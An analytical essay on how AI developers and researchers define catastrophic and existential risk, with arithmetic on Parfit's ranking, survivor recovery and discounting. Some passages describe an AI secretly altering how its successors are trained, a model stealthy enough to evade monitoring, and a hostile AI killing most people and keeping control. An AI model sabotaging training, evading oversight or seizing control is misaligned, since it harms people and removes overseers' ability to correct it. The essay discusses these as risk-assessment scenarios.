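One of OpenAI's two thresholds appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and European rules. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. When it released the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

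The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is an objection to relying on a low threshold alone, because a safety team has limited time and could spend most of it on smaller scenarios if every one with more than 50 deaths counts as catastrophic.

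The higher threshold still does not separate disasters that kill thousands from extinction. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set no fixed number of deaths. It mentioned the difference, but included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk.

The 2025 version also considers whether harm can be undone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a dangerous capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. If "severe" has the meaning given above, an irreversible loss of control that caused no deaths or injuries would count as severe only if it caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

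For day-to-day decisions, OpenAI relies much more on a model's capabilities than on projected deaths. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier outperforms the most expert humans in most complex projects, can operate alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. These criteria could identify a model capable of permanently disempowering people even if no one had died yet. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

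Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk" has no casualty threshold. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April, uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic intends the term in its plain meaning and addresses the statutory threshold in SB 53 in separate documents. It has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

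One of the thresholds in version 3.1 concerns AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A system could cross this threshold years before the catastrophe and without causing any casualties. For example, an AI system inside a company might secretly alter how its successors are trained. The wording emphasizes permanence, but it describes a permanent rise in risk rather than a permanent loss of potential.

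This definition can cover catastrophes without casualties, which a count misses, but it is harder to enforce. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company can follow such a policy voluntarily and revise it when the wording proves unclear, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a risk was existential to a judge who might never have considered the question.

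### Death tolls as a ranking

Officials applying a legal casualty threshold need to know only whether an event crosses it. Analysts comparing risks also need to know how far above the threshold each outcome lies, and they often use severity bands for this.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Nuclear engineers identify sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and estimate the likelihood of each. For AI, assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm in society. They assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and a software tool combines the results into a report card.

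Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little or no historical data on unprecedented disasters. Nobody could forecast a pandemic's toll precisely enough to distinguish 20 million deaths from 30 million, so it makes sense to put both in the same band. But the lack of data is a poor reason to leave extinction without its own level, because an assessor who cannot estimate the toll to within a factor of ten may still have evidence about whether anyone would survive, such as whether a pathogen could reach isolated communities.

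If the highest band begins at 500 million deaths, about 6 percent of humanity, it includes both a plague that 94 percent of people survive and the death of everyone. This problem is easy to overlook because the world's population is only about 16 times that threshold, so the band spans little more than one order of magnitude and looks no coarser than the others.

Any tool that calculates expected deaths from bands also has to assign each band a number. If it uses the top band's lower limit of 500 million, it counts extinction as a sixteenth of its actual death toll. The logarithmic midpoint, about 2 billion, still understates extinction by a factor of four and overstates a plague that kills 500 million by the same factor. These figures count only people alive now, so they understate extinction even more if it also forfeits a valuable future.

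### A million deaths and authoritarian lock-in

The top severity level covers a much wider range of outcomes in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five severity levels between late 2025 and late 2030. The paper describes the upper levels as follows.

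| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Example of intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | not given |
| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | not given |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Catastrophic is the highest level, so it includes human extinction. Death tolls within that level can vary by a factor of 8,200.

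The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest mean severity. These figures are not estimates of extinction. In an earlier forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, forecasters gave extinction from AI roughly a 3 percent chance over the whole century. The two groups answered different questions about different periods, so their figures can't be meaningfully subtracted. The contrast still suggests that most of what the experts were predicting falls well short of extinction, though the share can't be determined from their answers.

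The risks of inequality and unemployment, and of environmental harm, also stayed above 10 percent in a scenario where people take pragmatic measures against AI risks. An expert could give an estimate that high by expecting $100 billion in losses and few deaths. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States alone about 160 times that amount, according to the estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite.

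The following invented example shows how a shared top band can hide a difference that matters even to someone who counts only deaths. Assume that a catastrophic outcome scores 5 on the five-point scale, and that both risks otherwise cause negligible harm, which scores 1.

| Measure | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing 2 million people | 10% | 9% |
| Chance of killing everyone | 0% | 1% |
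| Chance of a catastrophic outcome | 10% | 10% |
| Mean severity | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | about 82 million |

Risk B has about 400 times as many expected deaths, yet the scale gives both risks the same result. Someone who disagrees with Parfit and thinks the deaths are the whole loss has just as much reason to reject this ranking.

Mean severity is also weak because it treats every step on the scale as equal, so going from negligible to minor harm counts as much as going from severe to catastrophic. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both had a mean severity of 3.49, although the experts put their chances of causing a catastrophe at 21.5 and 16.6 percent. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the real difference in expert opinion may be small, but the equal means could not have revealed it.

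Unlike a pure casualty count, the scale covers a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely. But Saeri and colleagues doubt that the examples in each level are equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths than to more than one million. They used the scale because they needed a way to compare very different harms, and they based it on the best existing frameworks they could find. They also warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

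### Why unlike harms can share a trigger

The dollar and death figures in the top level do not match either. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley took from American transport officials, $100 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, one seventieth of the million deaths in the same level. This mismatch is an error in a ranking, because outcomes in the same level are supposed to be about equally bad.

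SB 53 has a similar mismatch. At the same rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 140 deaths, nearly three times the law's threshold of 50. This is harmless because the law joins the two harms with "or", which means only that either is serious enough to require a risk assessment, not that they are equally bad. People who disagree about how many deaths would be as bad as a ruined economy can still agree that both harms deserve the government's attention.

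A law with a low casualty threshold can cover extinction without anyone having to compare extinction with a smaller disaster. The threshold works best when a single event would kill everyone. The law would miss a loss of control that kills no one unless another criterion covers it. A threshold of 50 deaths, for example, also can't be used to decide how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing an accident that kills 51 people.

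Legislators could cover more of the cases in which nobody dies by adding another alternative after the word "or", such as a loss of control that people probably could not reverse. They would not need to decide how many deaths this equals. But the test would lose some of the simplicity that made a number attractive, because courts would have to judge whether people could regain control.

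## Whether survivors of near-extinction would recover

Parfit's ranking assumes that the surviving 1 percent rebuild. If they might fail, a war that kills 99 percent of people also endangers the future, so it causes part of the loss that Parfit attributed to the last deaths. The size of that part depends on r, the probability that survivors recover the future that extinction would prevent.

### The arithmetic with uncertain recovery

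As before, N is the number of people alive now and F is the value of that future, measured in present lives. Suppose survivors either recover all of F, with probability r, or lose all of it. In expectation:

- Peace preserves N + F.
- The 99 percent war preserves 0.01N + rF.
- Extinction preserves nothing.

The loss from the 99 percent war is now 0.99N + (1 − r)F, and the final increment is 0.01N + rF. The final increment is larger when

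(2r − 1)F > 0.98N.

With N at 8.2 billion, the right-hand side is about 8.04 billion. F must then exceed about 10 billion lives if r = 0.9, and about 40 billion if r = 0.6. If r is 0.5 or lower, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so no future is large enough.

If recovery is doubtful, a war that kills 99 percent of people already eliminates much of humanity's expected future. When the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding, the war eliminates half of that future, and killing the survivors would eliminate the other half. The war also kills 99 times as many people, so it is a greater loss than killing the survivors.

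The table shows how the comparison changes with r. The last column uses Sagan's 500 trillion future lives.

| Chance of recovery (r) | F needed for Parfit's ranking | Final increment divided by the loss from the 99 percent war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.04 billion | about 62,000 |
| 0.99 | 8.2 billion | about 99 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 9 |
| 0.6 | 40 billion | about 1.5 |
| 0.5 | no value is enough | just under 1 |
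| 0.25 | no value is enough | about 0.33 |

Even a 1 percent chance that survivors fail to recover means an expected loss of 5 trillion of Sagan's future lives, about 600 times the number of people the war kills. This reduces the ratio from 62,000 to 99. For any very large future, the ratio is close to r/(1 − r), so increasing F further does not restore it. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit about which loss is greater but doubt that it is "very much greater".

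The casualty count is also a poor measure when r is low. On Sagan's figures, the expected loss from the war at r = 0.5 is about 250 trillion lives, and the people it kills make up about 0.003 percent of that.

Uncertain recovery also affects which events count as existential catastrophes. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If r were 0.6, a war that killed 99 percent of people would reduce the expected value of the future by 40 percent on the day it happened. It would arguably qualify as an existential catastrophe even if the survivors' descendants later recovered everything.

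Survivors might also recover only part of what they lost. Rozendal argues that we should expect global catastrophes short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. If survivors had a 95 percent chance of rebuilding, but the civilisation they built was worth on average 60 percent of F, they would keep 57 percent of F in expectation. The formula still works if r stands for this expected share, which can be far lower than the chance of regaining modern technology.

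### Whether enough people would stay alive

Few people have studied whether survivors of near-extinction would recover. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which their country probably no longer exists.

The most detailed analysis is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). She examined three hypothetical disasters, each starting from a population of eight billion, and estimated the point at which the chance of extinction would pass 50 percent.

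| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 billion | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 800 million | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 7.9992 billion | 800,000 | fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 7.99992 billion | 80,000 | below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 7.999992 billion | 8,000 | above 50% |

The disasters that kill 90 and 99.99 percent of people also include wrecked infrastructure and a period of severe cold. Parfit's war would leave about 82 million survivors, which puts it between these two.

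Rodriguez expects people to live at first on leftover food and goods, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. After a nuclear winter, they might need unusual methods of growing food for up to a decade. Many would already know how to farm. She estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, so if they died at the same rate as everyone else, 10 to 20 million would survive a war that killed 99 percent of people.

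But knowing how to live in one place may not help much in another. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic while Inuit lived in the same region. The explorers did not know the local hunting techniques. Survivors of a war who had to leave their land could face the same difficulty.

Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one group would miss the others. She illustrates this by assuming that each group's fate is independent. If we apply her method to Parfit's war, and the 82 million survivors lived in 820 groups of 100,000, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99^820, or about 1 in 3,800. With 82 groups of a million, it would be 44 percent, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that size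 would be so likely to die out.

This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5 percent chance of a worldwide condition that no group could survive, such as a much longer winter than expected, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 percent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures would be too low if the groups' chances of survival were linked, and that a nuclear winter would affect all the groups to some degree. She considers independence a fairly safe assumption when only 800,000 people are left, because they would live far apart and travel little.

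Her conclusions are provisional. She calls the work a first step, and parts of it rely on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She asks only whether collapse would lead to extinction fairly directly, within about a generation, and does not consider extinction from a second catastrophe or a slow decline over centuries.

### How few people are enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000, provided the sexes are reasonably balanced. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today.

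Falling below the minimum would raise the risk of extinction by making inherited diseases more common, but it would not make extinction certain. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million people who descend from roughly 350 individuals living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers have grown rapidly. However, their founders had towns, markets and much larger populations around them, which the last few hundred people on Earth would not have.

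Human ancestors may have survived severe population bottlenecks, but geneticists dispute when these happened and how severe they were. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) inferred from present-day genomes that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Other geneticists have argued that the method could produce this pattern even if the population never crashed. Some researchers have linked a later bottleneck to the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, but people seem to have kept living at some archaeological sites through the eruption, which is evidence against a worldwide collapse.

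A bottleneck 900,000 years ago would have involved an earlier human species that already lived by foraging. It would show that a small population can last a very long time, but not that people who depend on supermarkets can become foragers quickly. Genetic evidence of survival is also subject to a selection effect, because only the descendants of survivors can look for bottlenecks in their own genes.

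Neither the genetic minimum nor the bottlenecks show how many people it would take to rebuild a civilisation. A thousand people could keep the species going and still lose writing, metalworking and most of their crops before their numbers grew.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

In a later part of the same project, Rodriguez estimated the chance of regaining technological civilisation at between 97 and 99.99 percent. The estimate comes from a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020, which she now calls incomplete and probably wrong in places.

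In a pessimistic case, survivors go back to hunting and gathering, and their descendants have to repeat both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People in several separate regions took up farming after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that the survivors' descendants would do so too. Whether they would industrialise again is harder to judge because industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, whereas others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

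A single case of industrialisation allows very different estimates of how long it usually takes. Rodriguez calculates that the average wait from the start of agricultural civilisation is about 10,000 years if industrialisation had an even chance of happening as early as it did, and 90,000 years if it had only a 10 percent chance.

The philosopher Karim Jebari also doubts that industrialisation would recur. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a commentary on one of his talks, replies that other societies might have industrialised independently within a few centuries if British methods had not reached them first. The commentary calls this reply very speculative and leaves the chance of recovery open.

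Rodriguez expects leftover machines, materials and books to make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast as humanity's original path to industry, so that it would take between 100 and 33,000 years. She then estimates people's chance of escaping natural extinction for that long. The survival of the genus *Homo* so far suggests an annual risk of about 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the chance of survival is 99.99 percent over 100 years and slightly over 96 percent over 33,000 years, the latter being close to the bottom of her range of estimates.

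Because this method assumes that people will rebuild if they avoid natural extinction for long enough, it cannot estimate how likely they are to survive without ever rebuilding. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

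In the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic about recovery, though he thinks it could take centuries. He advised Rodriguez on the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. Haydn Belfield surveys the question in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection about societies that collapsed or came through disasters. Historical cases are only a partial guide to r because the rest of the world carried on when one society collapsed. Neighbouring societies could trade with the survivors, resettle the land and preserve knowledge the survivors had lost.

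### Why recovery might fail

People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. What remains is often deep underground or under the sea, and extracting it takes machines that themselves need fuel. Survivors could salvage metals from ruined cities, but for energy they might use charcoal, water power and wind in place of coal and oil. These sources could be enough for a small population, but it is less clear whether they could support the growth of heavy industry.

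Knowledge could also disappear. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder if it takes longer than a human lifespan, because everyone who ran the old systems will have died. *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront (Nell Watson)* summarises Watson's argument that much present knowledge exists only in people's memories or on media that survivors could not read. She recommends storing instructions for several generations of technology, since a society that cannot make microchips may still be able to build a steam engine. Books would survive in many places, but some skills are hard to learn from them.

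A weakened world would also be more exposed to later disasters. Suppose the annual risk of extinction after the war were ten times Rodriguez's natural rate, or 1 in 87,000. If survivors needed 1,000 years to rebuild, they would have almost a 99 percent chance of lasting that long. If they needed 33,000 years, the chance would fall to 68 percent. The danger of a slow recovery might therefore depend on how high the annual risk is. *Population After a Catastrophe* uses population dynamics to study the long-term effects of disasters that do not cause extinction, and concludes that avoiding such disasters should rank alongside avoiding existential catastrophes.

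A civilisation that recovers modern technology also recovers the means to destroy itself. If survivors had a 95 percent chance of rebuilding, and then a 20 percent chance of destroying themselves before they reached safety, their chance of recovering the long-term future would be 76 percent. A civilisation that avoided the war would face similar dangers, so only the additional risk after the war should reduce r. That additional risk might be higher if the survivors were poorer or more hostile to one another, or lower if they had learned from the disaster.

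Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, are less confident than Rodriguez. In Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, 31 of them give a 60.6 percent chance of recovery to five billion by the year 3000 if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 and extinction does not follow within 20 years. A related forecast shown with Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) puts the chance of extinction within those 20 years at 22 percent. Combining the two figures gives a 47 percent chance of recovery. The first forecast was once 75 percent, which would make the combined chance 59 percent.

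These numbers lie on either side of the point where Parfit's ranking reverses, but they are not estimates of r. A smaller population could have a flourishing civilisation, and people could recover after the year 3000. The forecasts also cover every cause of a population crash, including causes that might still be killing people.

### Counting survivors instead of deaths

Rodriguez's table shows why the number of survivors may be a better measure than the number of deaths. She thinks extinction is less likely than not with 80,000 survivors, but more likely than not with 8,000. The number of survivors falls by a factor of ten between these cases, while the death toll rises by only 0.0009 percent. A severity scale with bands for powers of ten would put the two cases in different bands if it counted survivors, but in the same band if it counted deaths.

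The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used both kinds of measure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, discussed threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's views much. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives its definitions:

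- In a catastrophe, more than 10 percent of humans die within five years.
- In an extinction event, the human population falls below 5,000.

With 8.2 billion people alive, a catastrophe starts at 820 million deaths. The extinction threshold requires about 99.99994 percent of people to die. Rather than estimate that percentage, a forecaster can ask whether 5,000 people would be left, because evidence about bunkers, islands and isolated communities bears directly on that question.

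The definition of a catastrophe also has a time limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* estimates that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over decades. It is therefore unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants considered a catastrophe by 2100 much more likely than extinction. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent.

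The 5,000 threshold is still a convention. It is above Rodriguez's minimum viable population and somewhat below the range in which she thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival, so it could include a few disasters from which humanity recovers. In a ruined climate, 50,000 people with no seeds might be less likely to recover than 4,000 farmers on a fertile island. A useful count of survivors would also record where they are, whether the groups can reach one another, and what food, tools and skills they have.

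Nor does a survivor count detect permanent disempowerment, in which all 8.2 billion people might still be alive.

### If the cause is a hostile AI

A nuclear war stops when both sides have used or lost their weapons, and a plague may die out when the remaining people live too far apart to infect one another. Survivors then have to cope with cold, hunger and disease, but nothing is searching for them. An AI system that killed 99 percent of people and kept running might go on to kill the rest. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be one reason tournament participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction.

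The medians Hadshar reports for 2100 allow a rough comparison. The last column divides one median by the other, so these ratios are not any forecaster's own estimates.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
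| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The two groups disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but both sets of forecasts suggest that one would be far more likely than a nuclear catastrophe to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released, so they are poor evidence about the current level of AI risk. The comparison between AI and nuclear catastrophes depends less on how fast AI has advanced since then.

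Rodriguez's argument from scattered groups is much weaker when the threat is an adversary, because the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent. A remote valley may escape a drought that ruins its neighbours, but an AI system that could find and attack one valley could probably do the same to the next.

Some tournament participants doubted that an AI would kill the millions of people who live in very remote places, because doing so would take a lot of effort for little benefit and the AI might look for resources in space instead. Others replied that an AI could use up resources people need or make the Earth too cold for them without hunting anyone down. A powerful AI might also keep some people alive because it had a slight reason to and doing so took very little effort.

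If the AI controlled the world's industry and could stop anyone from building a rival, however, millions of people might survive for centuries with no prospect of recovery. Then r would be close to zero. The disaster that killed 99 percent of people would already have caused a loss of 0.99N + F, and the deaths of the survivors would add only 0.01N, or 82 million lives. This would reverse Parfit's ranking, even for someone who valued the future as highly as he did.

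AI could also cause a disaster and then stop being a threat. Astral Codex Ten mentions a war that humans win and an AI that helps terrorists build a biological weapon but cannot kill the people who remain. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips might break down soon after killing them. Survivors would then be in much the same position as after any other war or plague.

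Suppose a hostile AI kills 99 percent of people and has probability a of remaining in control afterward. If survivors cannot recover when it remains in control, but otherwise have a 90 percent chance, their overall probability of recovery is r = 0.9(1 − a). This is below one half when a is more than about 44 percent. Because r depends on the cause of the catastrophe, Rodriguez's estimates for wars and pandemics should not be applied to AI without an estimate of a.

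### Evidence that would narrow r

Rodriguez suggests several inexpensive projects. Experts could act as power plant operators, generals and national leaders in a simulated collapse, to test assumptions about whether people would cooperate. Researchers could also calculate how frequent and severe natural shocks would have to be to wipe out populations of different sizes. For a nuclear winter, regional estimates of harvests, fisheries and food stocks would help show whether some groups would be safe when others starved. Evidence about such shared dangers is more useful than a better estimate of the average group's chances, because if hundreds of groups faced independent risks, at least one would very likely survive at almost any average.

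To help determine whether survivors could rebuild, geologists could survey how much coal and ore people could still reach with simple tools. Engineers could test whether small communities can make fertiliser, steel and engines from scrap and written instructions. Historians may learn more about how close Rome and Song China came to industrialising, but they will still have only one completed case of industrialisation. Better dating of ancient population bottlenecks would mainly help estimate how long small populations can last.

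For AI, researchers could examine how long data centres, power grids and chip factories would keep working without people, and how quickly automation is changing this. The findings would help them judge whether a hostile system could remain in control after a disaster, but not what it would try to do with the survivors.

If F is very large, showing that r is above one half is enough to support Parfit's ranking. Estimating how much greater the final loss is requires much better evidence, because raising the chance of recovery from 90 to 99 percent changes the answer from about 9 times to about 99 times.

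## How much the lost future weighs

Those ratios assume that F, the value of the future that extinction would destroy, is enormous. Sagan and Bostrom based their estimates on the number of future people. Turning that number into a value requires deciding how much it matters if a life never begins and whether lives in the distant future matter less. It also requires estimating how likely humanity is to survive long enough for those people to live.

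### Lives that never begin

On the total view, every future life counts in full, so F is the expected number of future lives, adjusted for how good they are. Bostrom's most conservative estimate puts F at 10^16. On a person-affecting view like Roberts's, happy people who are never born lose nothing that counts, so F is zero, or negative if future misery still counts.

If creating happy people has no value, a larger estimate of how many could exist does not add any. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that neutrality about creating happy people may remain a strong objection even when the numbers are astronomical, whereas many other objections struggle to.

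A bounded view falls between these two. Each extra life adds something, but less than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. If n is the number of future lives and K the ceiling, one simple version is

F = nK / (n + K).

If the total value of future lives has a ceiling of 100 billion present lives, the first 8.2 billion future lives are worth 7.6 billion present ones. Sagan's 500 trillion future lives are worth 99.98 billion and Bostrom's 10^16 only slightly more, so choosing between their estimates barely changes the result. If survivors are certain to recover, losing the last one percent of people is then about 12 times as bad as losing the first 99 percent. With a ceiling of 5 billion, losing the last one percent is less bad than losing the first 99 percent.

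This version puts a ceiling on the value of future lives but counts everyone alive now in full. If the same ceiling applied to everyone, and 10^16 people were still to come, the total would be so close to its maximum that removing 8 billion people would barely lower it. By the formula above, a war that killed 99 percent of humanity, followed by recovery, would lower the total by less than the value of one life, while extinction would lower it by nearly 100 billion. A uniform ceiling therefore strengthens Parfit's ranking, but only by making 8 billion deaths trivial. To avoid this, a defender of the bounded view has to treat present people as special, which is much of what person-affecting views do.

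### A constant discount rate

Economists usually give future benefits less weight the later they arrive. Suppose a constant population of 8.2 billion, in which everyone lives for 100 years, so that 82 million people are born each year. At an annual discount rate d, a life that begins t years from now counts 1/(1 + d)^t as much as one that begins today. Adding up all future births, forever, gives

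F = 82 million / d.

At 1 percent, F is 82 million divided by 0.01, or 8.2 billion, which is only just enough for Parfit's ranking if recovery is certain. Births in the next 70 years contribute half of this value, and births more than 1,000 years from now contribute about 0.005 percent, so F is almost the same whether humanity lasts for a thousand years or a billion.

| Annual discount rate | F | Final increment divided by the loss from the 99 percent war | Lives beginning in 500 years that equal one beginning now |
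|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 billion | about 10 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 8.2 billion | about 1.02 | 145 |
| 3% | 2.7 billion | about 0.35 | 2.6 million |

The last column shows why many philosophers reject pure time preference, the idea that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Discounting lives at 3 percent a year implies that a government should let 2.6 million people die 500 years from now to save one person today. Economists also discount money because they expect future people to be richer, but this gives no reason to value those people's lives less.

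A better reason to discount future lives is that those people may never exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, points out that economists routinely apply an annual discount rate because everyone might be dead by then. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 percent a year, which implies an extinction risk of about 9.5 percent per century. A discount rate chosen this way is a forecast of extinction risk, and it could be wrong.

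### If the risk of extinction stays high

Thorstad shows how much such a forecast matters in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r*. (This is separate from r, the chance that survivors recover.) A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r*)^i, so the expected value of the future is

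v(1 − r*) + v(1 − r*)² + v(1 − r*)³ + … = v(1 − r*)/r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r* to (1 − f)r*, without affecting later risks. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and an expected v(1 − r*)/r* for the later ones, which together come to v/r*. The policy raises the chance of surviving by fr*, so its value is

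fr* × v/r* = fv.

Halving a 20 percent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 percent risk, because when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter. Eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth only one century.

When reductions in risk are measured in percentage points, a higher estimate of the risk lowers the value of prevention. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.01v/r*, which is half of a century's value if the risk is 2 percent and a twentieth if it is 20 percent.

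Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because they could have more people or better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r*. If the risk is 20 percent per century, eliminating this century's risk is worth five present centuries. Thorstad also considers faster growth, including value that grows with the cube of time, which could happen if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. The table shows the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, measured in present centuries.

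| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

The more optimistic the assumption about growth, the more a high risk reduces the value of prevention. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth would last, partly because leading demographic models project a shrinking population.

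The model also casts doubt on Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. That reduction is in the total risk over a billion years. Thorstad points out that humanity would need a risk of about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 percent, to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. People alive now can do little about the risk in most of those centuries.

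Thorstad makes a similar correction to a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing engineered pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, and in their most favourable case, prevention cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, most of those years would never happen anyway, and the cost rises to $50. That is still below the roughly $100 that Thorstad takes as the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities. In a less favourable case, the cost rises from $31 to $12,500, well above that benchmark.

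These results are about what a policy achieves, whereas Parfit asked what extinction would destroy. If a century at today's population is worth about N present lives, a constant 20 percent risk per century gives an F of about 4N, or 33 billion. If survivors are certain to recover, losing the last one percent of people is still about four times as bad as losing the first 99 percent, and the ranking reverses only if the risk is above about 50 percent per century. If recovery is uncertain, the ranking is more fragile. With an F of 4N, it holds only if survivors have at least a 62 percent chance of recovering. High risk therefore weakens the claim that the last loss is "very much greater" far more than it weakens the claim that it is greater.

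### Whether the danger will pass

The most promising reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. Sagan thought that a civilisation that learns how to destroy itself enters a "time of perils" and becomes much safer if it survives.

Suppose the danger lasts L centuries at a risk of r* and that the future afterwards is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth roughly

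f × r* × (1 − r*)^(L − 1) × S,

plus a small amount, at most fv, for the dangerous centuries themselves. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and then 0.1 percent, S is worth 999 centuries, and a 10 percent cut is worth about 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the cut is worth 160. But if the danger lasts ten centuries instead of two, the 16 falls to 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1.

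*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time they have.

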